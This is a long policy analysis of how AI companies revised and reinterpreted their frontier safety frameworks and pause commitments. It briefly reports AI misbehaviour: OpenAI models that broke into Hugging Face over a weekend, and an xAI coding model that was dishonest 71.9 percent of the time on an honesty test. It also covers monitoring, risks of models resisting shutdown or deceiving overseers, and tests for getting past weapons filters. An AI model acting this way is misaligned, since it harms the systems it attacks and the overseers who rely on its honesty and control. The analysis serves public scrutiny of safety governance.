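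Critics saw the clause as encouraging a race. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Stein-Perlman also distrusts OpenAI but thought the clause was good, because it could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate if that ever happened. Mowshowitz thought the clause could also discourage recklessness, because a reckless developer would know that its rivals could follow, and OpenAI would be drawing attention to the recklessness. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival, and suggested that a trusted third party compare the safeguards so that two companies could not each claim that the other was reckless.

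The promise to stay more protective than a rival requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself makes every judgement under the clause. It can also take rivals into account outside the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. If dangerous models are already widespread, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient without meeting the competitor clause's extra conditions, such as public acknowledgement.

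### The promises missing from OpenAI's changelog

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company on X of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His example was a promise to test fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. A model with extra training in virology may show abilities that even a skilled user could not bring out by asking the original model questions.

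The two texts support him. In 2023, OpenAI promised to run its tests "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". In version 2, it says instead that its methods should depend on how much access people will have to the model, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if it releases the weights. In the closest changelog entry, the sixth, OpenAI describes the new section as providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, but does not disclose that it narrowed a promise.

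Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on the changelog. A comparison of the two versions shows that OpenAI narrowed at least two more promises about testing without listing the changes there.

| Promise in 2023 | Version 2 | Changelog |
|---|---|---|
| Test versions of the model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning appears only as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release. | Not listed |
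| Test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | OpenAI tests before release, and during development if its forecasts justify it. | Not listed |
| Have independent third parties audit the test results | OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants it and they are available. | Not listed |
| Hold safety drills, ideally at least once a year | The framework no longer provides for drills. | Listed |

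The change to the testing schedule may matter most for a pause. OpenAI can stop developing a Critical model only if it finds out during development that the model is Critical. Its 2023 schedule was stricter than Anthropic's, which required a test after every fourfold increase. OpenAI argued that models now improve without large new training runs, which is a good reason to test on other occasions too, but a weaker reason to drop the fixed schedule.

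The narrower promise on fine-tuning also has some merit. People who can use a model only through OpenAI's service cannot train it however they like, so testing a specially trained version may overstate the danger. OpenAI still aims to test versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, and it must reconsider its assessment if it starts letting customers fine-tune a model. But a thief who copied the weights could train the model freely, and tests on fine-tuned versions can also give an early sign of what the next model will do without special training.

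OpenAI may not have been keeping the old promise. Before the revision, Adler praised the promise in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, noting that no other company had promised as much. But he found little public evidence that OpenAI was keeping it. Stein-Perlman wrote that the company had ignored both this promise and the one on audits. He called the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest".

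Adler objected mainly to OpenAI's lack of candour. He thought it better to drop a promise than "to keep it and just not follow", as quoted in *OpenAI says it could 'adjust' AI model safeguards* (2025), but wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off. He also said he was "overall happy" with the update. On the day of the release, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". The spokesperson was responding to a report that the company had cut its testing time from months to days, and did not address the missing entry.

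OpenAI did run such tests in at least one case that the new wording covers. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to see whether an attacker could push it past a threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, under an agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published.

### How firmly Google DeepMind promises to stop

Google DeepMind began with a weaker pause commitment than OpenAI or Anthropic, since it could add other protocols instead of pausing. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The tests would give a warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute of a threshold. A model that just missed triggering the warning could therefore reach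 the threshold as the next test was due, whereas Anthropic's original schedule left a margin.

In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) loosened its rule about pausing development. Its response to a warning "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold, so a pause became one option among several. The rule about release became clearer, because a model past a threshold could be generally released only after an internal body approved the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. Version 2.0 also recommended a level of security for each threshold, which the 2024 version had not done.

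Google DeepMind also wrote that some of these protections would do little good unless the whole industry adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This has much the same effect as OpenAI's competitor clause, but with fewer conditions. Google DeepMind does not have to confirm that a particular rival has done something dangerous, or promise to stay safer than that rival.

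The original seven thresholds covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also dropped the separate threshold for a model that can acquire resources and run copies of itself, and added an approach to models that might deceive people into giving up control. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described such deception as a theoretical problem at the time.

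Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in September 2025. Version 3.0 covers the risk that a model might resist being shut down or modified, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. It also adds a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. This is a version of the persuasion risk that OpenAI had decided to leave out of its own framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside Google, where a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous even without a public release.

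Google DeepMind (2025) announced that version 3.0 also "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. This change is harder to judge, because a sharper definition makes it easier to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold but can also exclude models that a broader one would have included. In April 2026, version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

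According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, this version also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded sophisticated insiders from its level 3 standard in May 2025. The analysis judged the update an improvement overall, but found the new governance section thin and noted that Google DeepMind still relied mostly on its own judgement.

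### Meta and xAI

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level. Although the promise to stop looks firmer than Google DeepMind's hold, it applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough for the planned release. If a rival released a model that could do the same thing, Meta might conclude that its own no longer uniquely enabled the scenario, and could then continue without amending its framework or announcing an exception.

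xAI's draft, also from February 2025, committed the company to very little, because it applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but did so only in August. The replacement was a strengthening, since it set numerical limits for releasing a model. One requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for dangerous information. Another requires it to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

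Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", but the second limit would allow a model that lies in 49 percent of cases. Both limits also measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on. A model that rarely gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of requests may still give them to a determined attacker. OpenAI had abandoned a similar approach four months earlier because of this weakness.

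### What the revisions have in common

The companies often moved in the same direction at about the same time. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for their strictest rules. In the same six months, all three made their safeguards depend more on what rivals do, and Meta included a similar comparison with rivals in its thresholds.

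Some of these changes imitated other developers' policies. OpenAI acknowledged that its Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's and that its criteria for choosing which risks to track drew partly on Meta's. Imitation can spread exceptions as well as good ideas, and a company that loosens a rule after its rivals have done so will attract less criticism than the first to loosen it.

Most of the changes that strengthened the frameworks widened what they cover or required companies to gather more evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now pay more attention to models that act against their developers' wishes, and to the use of models inside the company. OpenAI's halt at Critical is the main case in which a company made its commitment to pause firmer. Many of the changes that weakened the frameworks replaced a fixed rule with a judgement, as when OpenAI dropped its testing schedule and its medium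 ceiling, or when Anthropic dropped its safety buffer. The new rules let companies respond to better evidence, but they make it harder for outsiders to show that a company should have paused.

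## How can a commitment weaken while its text stays the same?

A developer can weaken a pause commitment by reinterpreting its text instead of editing it. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards before "large-scale" use of a model inside the company, and 500 employees start using it. If the company decides that 500 people is not large-scale, it can continue without the safeguards. Neither a redline nor the changelog would show this reinterpretation.

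Companies have to interpret their frameworks, and they sometimes choose the stricter reading. An interpretation weakens a commitment if it requires less of the company than the ordinary meaning of the text. The company might read a term narrowly, decide that a rule does not cover a certain model, or explain away a test result. Change control that applies only to the text will miss these interpretations and may encourage them. If a company needs its board's approval to amend a rule but not to reinterpret it, it has a reason to reinterpret the rule instead.

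In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three such disputes, involving OpenAI, xAI and Google. She wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. The companies' documents support most of her account, though the case against Google is weaker than the other two.

### OpenAI and the safeguards for internal use

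On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. These results did not prove that the model had High capability, but OpenAI could not rule it out and treated the model as High as a precaution.

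Before such a model is used at large scale inside the company, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", meaning safeguards in case the model has harmful goals of its own. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

OpenAI argued that it did not need such a report. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework.

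The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk. OpenAI warns there that a model that can get around its controls and also act autonomously for long periods could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The column listing the required safeguards does not include the condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because a safeguard may be unnecessary where the risk it addresses is absent.

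Two other passages in the framework count against that reading. One already provides for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category, so the cyber rule would add little if it had the same condition. The other lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, with evidence that the Safety Advisory Group would review, rather than a reason to skip it.

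OpenAI's evidence on long-range autonomy was also limited, because it had no robust tests and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy, but it makes the ability harder to dismiss. OpenAI treated the model's cyber capability as High because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it could not measure it well.

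The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reported that Mowshowitz and Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the model had completed its full testing and governance process. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

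The critics' reading of the text is more convincing, although OpenAI had seen no sign that this model was inclined to act against the company's wishes. Later events showed why safeguards for internal use matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed.

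A second dispute about the framework followed that month, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics asked whether those models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the framework meant they had, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. The text leaves some room for doubt. One of the two criteria requires a model to find such flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems, and the other requires it to devise and carry out new attack strategies when given only a broad goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that OpenAI, when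 asked, did not say whether the models had reached the Critical level. The company said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a report. Until a company explains how it reads such criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it believes it must halt.

### xAI and the limit on dishonesty

xAI's rule left much less to interpret. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the company made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", the honesty test.

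Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for the company's new coding model. xAI wrote that this did "not currently pose serious concerns", because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But the framework has no exception for coding models, and the same card explains that xAI ran the test because people could use the model for general chat.

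Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that xAI had broken its safety policy and accused it of "trying to do so quietly" in The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025). xAI had published the score but did not mention the limit in the model card, so people would notice the breach only if they knew the framework.

The breach may not have made the model much more dangerous. Stein-Perlman himself had complained, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". xAI suggested that the high score came partly from training the model to answer any request that showed no clear harmful intent. Gallagher argued that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with coding agents, since they act on a user's behalf. If xAI thought the limit was a poor fit for coding models,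 it could have exempted them or chosen a better test.

It did neither. The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, keeps the sentence that sets the limit unchanged. Someone who compared only the two frameworks would conclude that nothing had happened to the limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) identified a related weakness in that xAI did not specify how crossing a threshold would lead to action. According to Gallagher, xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just within the limit.

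### Google and the model behind Deep Think

Google's dispute was about when an updated model needs a new risk assessment. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google would reassess a later version of a model if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning before it answers. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google called the update a "major upgrade". The new Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap may come from the extra reasoning time, but it is large enough to raise the question of whether the update needed a new assessment.

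When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published one, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the company said that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google described it as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think, in an announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Google DeepMind's web page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now uses the 3.1 name for the February release. These statements are hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first answer. That answer may have been loosely true, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. However, Google advertised the newer model as having more than double the reasoning performance of the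 older one in *The latest AI news we announced in February*.

The documents do not show that Google skipped the assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model had reached the warning level for cyberattacks, as its predecessor had, but none of the thresholds for severe risk. Google may have finished this work before 12 February and published it later, which its framework allowed. But for a week the public had a more capable model and only the evaluation of an older one. Google had been more careful before. In August 2025 it published a separate model card for an earlier version of Deep Think (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). In November it held back the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think for further safety testing, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* noted.

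Google then changed the rule in version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026. An increase in performance now requires a full assessment only if Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. In version 3.0, this concern explained the rule but was not a condition for applying it. Google also defined two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

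Version 3.1 explains more clearly when Google reassesses its models, which the Substack analysis of it described as an improvement. But the new text also makes a reassessment easier to avoid, and would have made the February release easier to defend. In its changelog, Google described the revision of this part of the framework only as "more detail on our risk management process".

### The shortfalls Anthropic reported about itself

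Outsiders found the problems at OpenAI, xAI and Google by comparing public documents. They could not have found most of the problems that Anthropic disclosed on 15 October 2024, when it published version 2.0 of its policy. After reviewing its first year, Anthropic reported four shortfalls and judged that each had posed minimal risk:

| Shortfall | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. | It clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months. |
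| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy. | It rewrote the unclear passage and promised to clarify ambiguities proactively. |
| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. | It began to track such gaps systematically. |
| It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer. | It dropped the buffer and noted in the new policy that it could not yet make such predictions reliably. |

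Anthropic changed its policy in response to three of the shortfalls and changed its practice in response to the fourth. It had failed to meet its rules on the interval and the buffer, and it then loosened both. Even if each change is reasonable, a company that relaxes every rule it fails to meet will improve its compliance record without changing its behaviour.

The change to the autonomy tasks is the clearest case of interpretation. Anthropic thought the new tasks were a stronger test of the same ability, and they may have been. It also conceded that its policy could be read as requiring an amendment, which would have needed the board's approval. By reading the policy the other way, staff could change the test without asking the board.

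Anthropic has since clarified at least one important term. Version 3.0 described a threshold at which AI doubles the rate of progress, which readers pointed out could mean either overall progress in AI or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic specified overall progress. That is probably the higher threshold, because progress also depends on computing power and may not double when researchers work twice as fast. Anthropic wrote that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. The edit did at least settle the question publicly, in a marked-up text, rather than in the safety report for a model Anthropic was about to release.

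### How to control interpretation

A developer could keep a public log of its interpretations, with an entry for each significant decision about what a rule means. It would publish the entry before it relied on it. OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex contained some of the necessary information, but OpenAI placed it deep in a long report and published it on the day of the release. A log entry might have looked like this:

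| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability |
| Question | Does the rule apply if the model may lack long-range autonomy? |
| Possible readings | It applies to every such model, or only to those with long-range autonomy. |
| Reading chosen | Only those with long-range autonomy |
| Evidence | Substitute tests and expert judgement, with no robust test available |
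| Effect | Staff can use the model widely without a Safeguards Report on misalignment. |
| Decision-maker | The person or group that approved the reading |

The line on the effect matters most, because it shows whether an apparent clarification weakens the commitment. A log would be easy to keep, and a company could leave out sensitive details about its security. However, it would contain only the interpretations that the company noticed and was willing to disclose. In March 2026, Anthropic published a procedure that lets employees ask informally about possible violations of its policy, and adding the answers to a log could help fill the gaps.

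Written definitions would prevent some disputes. Google's glossary has a useful format, although one of its definitions loosened a rule. Developers also need a way to test whether a model meets a definition. OpenAI's framework defined long-range autonomy, but the company could not reliably measure whether a model had it. In xAI's case, even a precise number did not help, because the company did not act on it.

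Companies could also adopt a rule to read any ambiguity in favour of the safeguard. Courts in many countries similarly interpret unclear contract terms against the party that wrote them. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to put the safeguards in place, limit its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, or amend the framework first. The rule should apply only where both readings are reasonable, or critics could block a release by inventing an ambiguity. The rule would give companies a reason to write clearly, but it might also lead them to promise less.

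Developers already take this approach to some doubts about what a model can do. OpenAI did so when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but found this increasingly difficult to establish with confidence. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A rule on ambiguity would extend the same caution to doubts about what the text means.

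Under all of these remedies, the company still settles disputes about its own commitments. OpenAI's framework gives its internal Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. As Gallagher observed, no independent body can settle such disputes before a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits" and clear authority over decisions.

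An outside panel could fill this gap if it had confidential access to the evidence and a short deadline, perhaps ten working days. It would decide only what the framework requires, not whether the model is safe. If it missed the deadline, the stricter reading would apply. The panel could have settled the OpenAI dispute largely from the framework's text. In Google's case, it would have needed to know which model was running and when the company had tested it, so it would have depended on the company for accurate records.

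### The objection that no text can foresee every case

Any rule will eventually apply to a case its authors did not expect, so a company that always followed the letter of its policy would sometimes act foolishly. Anthropic might have had to keep using weaker autonomy tests until its board could meet. xAI might have had to hold back a useful coding model because of a test that reveals little about catastrophic risk. Anthropic concluded from its first year with the policy that it needed more flexibility.

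This is a good argument for letting companies depart from a rule, but a weaker one for letting them do so without a public decision. It also fits the three disputes poorly, because none of them arose from an unforeseen case. xAI published a score above its limit less than a week after setting it. OpenAI wrote its rule for models with High cyber capability, and Google wrote its rule for more capable versions of existing models. Johnston made a similar point about OpenAI, telling Nolan that California's law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it "as needed", so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

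Amending a framework takes time, and a company may discover a faulty test only days before a release. It could then publish a temporary interpretation with its reasons. The interpretation would expire after, say, 60 days unless the board adopted it as an amendment. This would let the company act quickly on a genuine mistake without letting it avoid the board indefinitely.

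## What happened when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in 2026?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company instead recommended safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

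Anthropic made the change publicly, explained it, and followed its own rules for amending the policy. By July it had revised the new policy four times. In the autumn it delayed the training and release of new models, although no published threshold required it to.

### What version 3.0 took out

Version 3.0 still has thresholds and safeguards, but in most cases Anthropic no longer has to stop if the safeguards are late.

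The new policy covers four dangers. A model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It could help expert teams make new and worse ones. It could sabotage an organisation that relies on it, such as the company that built it. It could also automate research in fields where sudden progress would threaten international security, including AI itself. For each danger, Anthropic sets out a threshold, its own plans, and what it thinks every developer should do.

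Little changed in practice for known weapons. Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as its existing level 3 safeguards, whatever other companies do, and expected those protections to meet its recommendation for the industry.

The plans and the recommendations differ most for models that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover misuse by the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, and the chance that the model itself has dangerous goals.

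Anthropic's own plan is a list of projects. It will research unconventional forms of security, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding ways around its safeguards. It could finish all of these projects and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. Except in a few situations involving competitors, the policy would then let it continue if it published an explanation of why the benefits justified the risk.

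### When Anthropic still has to delay

An appendix on competitors contains two commitments to delay. Both concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
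| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. |
| At least one competitor is close and cannot make that argument. | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation it is in. | There is no fixed rule, and Anthropic uses its best judgement. |

A single careless competitor is therefore enough to cancel both commitments. Even without one, the first commitment may rarely apply, because it depends on having a lead, and Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A long delay would also use up that lead, which tends to bring the commitment to an end.

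The appendix reverses the old competitor clause. From 2024, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it found that a rival was proceeding dangerously without them. Now it has to delay only if it finds strong evidence that its rivals are either far behind or careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to decide. In those cases it is now free to proceed, whereas the old clause would have kept its safeguards in place.

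Neither commitment covers a model that is dangerous only because it helps people make weapons, although Anthropic still promises to apply its level 3 protections to such a model. A third commitment, in the appendix, applies if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

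### What the Risk Reports and the roadmap added

Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must assess how much risk remains after safeguards, discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

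If Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify proceeding, it must describe what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Outside reviewers can now challenge a Risk Report's reasoning and publish their disagreements, which they cannot do in the yearly review of procedures. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days. However, they cannot stop Anthropic from proceeding, and the company has to commission a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information.

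The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals that it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments". One goal was to build a method that finds ways past Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and met it on 6 October. The archive preserves the original wording and deadline, so readers can check whether Anthropic lowered the goal before reporting that it had met it.

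Meeting one goal early is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do when it is about to miss another. In the policy, Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal because it cannot achieve it. The policy requires Anthropic to share the roadmap with the board and the trust, but not to get either's approval for a change. Anthropic thus moved many of its plans for future safeguards into a document that it can amend more easily than the policy.

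### How Anthropic reworded the threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated research matters most in the new policy, because both commitments to delay depend on it. Anthropic has defined it in three ways since February.

Version 3.0 kept the earlier threshold of two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in a single year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, replaced this with two alternatives. Either Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons that probably included automated research. Anthropic would measure the doubling against how fast AI would have improved without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, so outsiders lost a fixed historical rate to compare progress against.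 But a model could now cross the threshold by being able to replace the staff, even before progress sped up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, added a second comparison. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research.

Suppose that AI used to improve ninefold a year. A chip shortage would now slow this to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Without the tools, the same progress would take two years (3 × 3), so the tools have doubled the rate, which would satisfy the speed test in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the old rate, so AI would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year.

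Anthropic explained that in a case like this, progress might continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". This reasoning is coherent because steady progress gives people more time to respond than accelerating progress does. But the new definition is harder to meet, which weakens the commitment. The commitment is also weaker because further acceleration must now "seem likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could" happen.

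METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. METR, which had extensive access to non-public information, agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, and crossing it would not necessarily have forced a delay. The review does show that the new outside reviews can produce public disagreement about a threshold.

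Anthropic made several smaller changes between April and July:

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Anthropic notes that it may pause in cases that the appendix does not cover. | It is free to be more cautious, but has no new duty. |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. | Anthropic has less control over who checks its work. |
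| 3.3 (26 May) | A model crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can replace a rare expert, and the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19. | The model must give more help, but a less destructive weapon counts. |
| 3.4 (8 July) | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance. | Secrets are safer, but fewer people can spot a mistake and object. |
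| 3.4 (8 July) | A report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. | Staff have more time to be thorough, but readers may miss recent developments. |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public report. | Readers know where information is missing. Anthropic's previous report had already done this. |

Anthropic acknowledged that its April rewording of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

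### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Anthropic mainly argued from a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own produce a bad result together. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence what happened next. Anthropic concluded that this could make the world less safe.

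The argument is strongest if rivals would continue regardless of a pause by a leading company, and weaker if such a pause would persuade governments to act or give rivals a reason to slow down. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One advantage of changing the rule early is that a company already losing a race will find it harder to judge fairly whether to change it.

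Still, the collective action problem cannot fully explain the rewrite, because the old competitor clause already covered reckless rivals. If Anthropic had been worried only about those rivals, it could have moved the clause out of its footnote and kept the rest of the commitment.

Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds a reason that the old clause did not address. A company that must stop when a model crosses a threshold is under pressure to declare that it has not. Few test results are clear enough to settle the question, so staff who think a stop would be a mistake can interpret ambiguous results as reassuring, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic was facing such a judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 that same month. Without an automatic stop, a company can more easily admit that a model may be dangerous, but the admission protects people less if the company does not have to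 act on it.

The last argument is against rigid rules. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models, and preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. An outdated list could also delay a model for no benefit.

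This is a good case for changing how the policy describes safeguards, but not for removing the commitment to pause. Anthropic could have promised to pause until it could make the strong argument, and it does promise this if it has a clear lead. The company recognised that developers would disagree about what makes such an argument good enough, so it recommended that third parties, ideally under national regulation, eventually judge every leading developer's arguments.

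### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and other critics objected that people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic's staff had described it as binding. Someone might have taken a job at the company because of the promise, or decided that strict regulation was less urgent, and amending the promise cannot undo those decisions.

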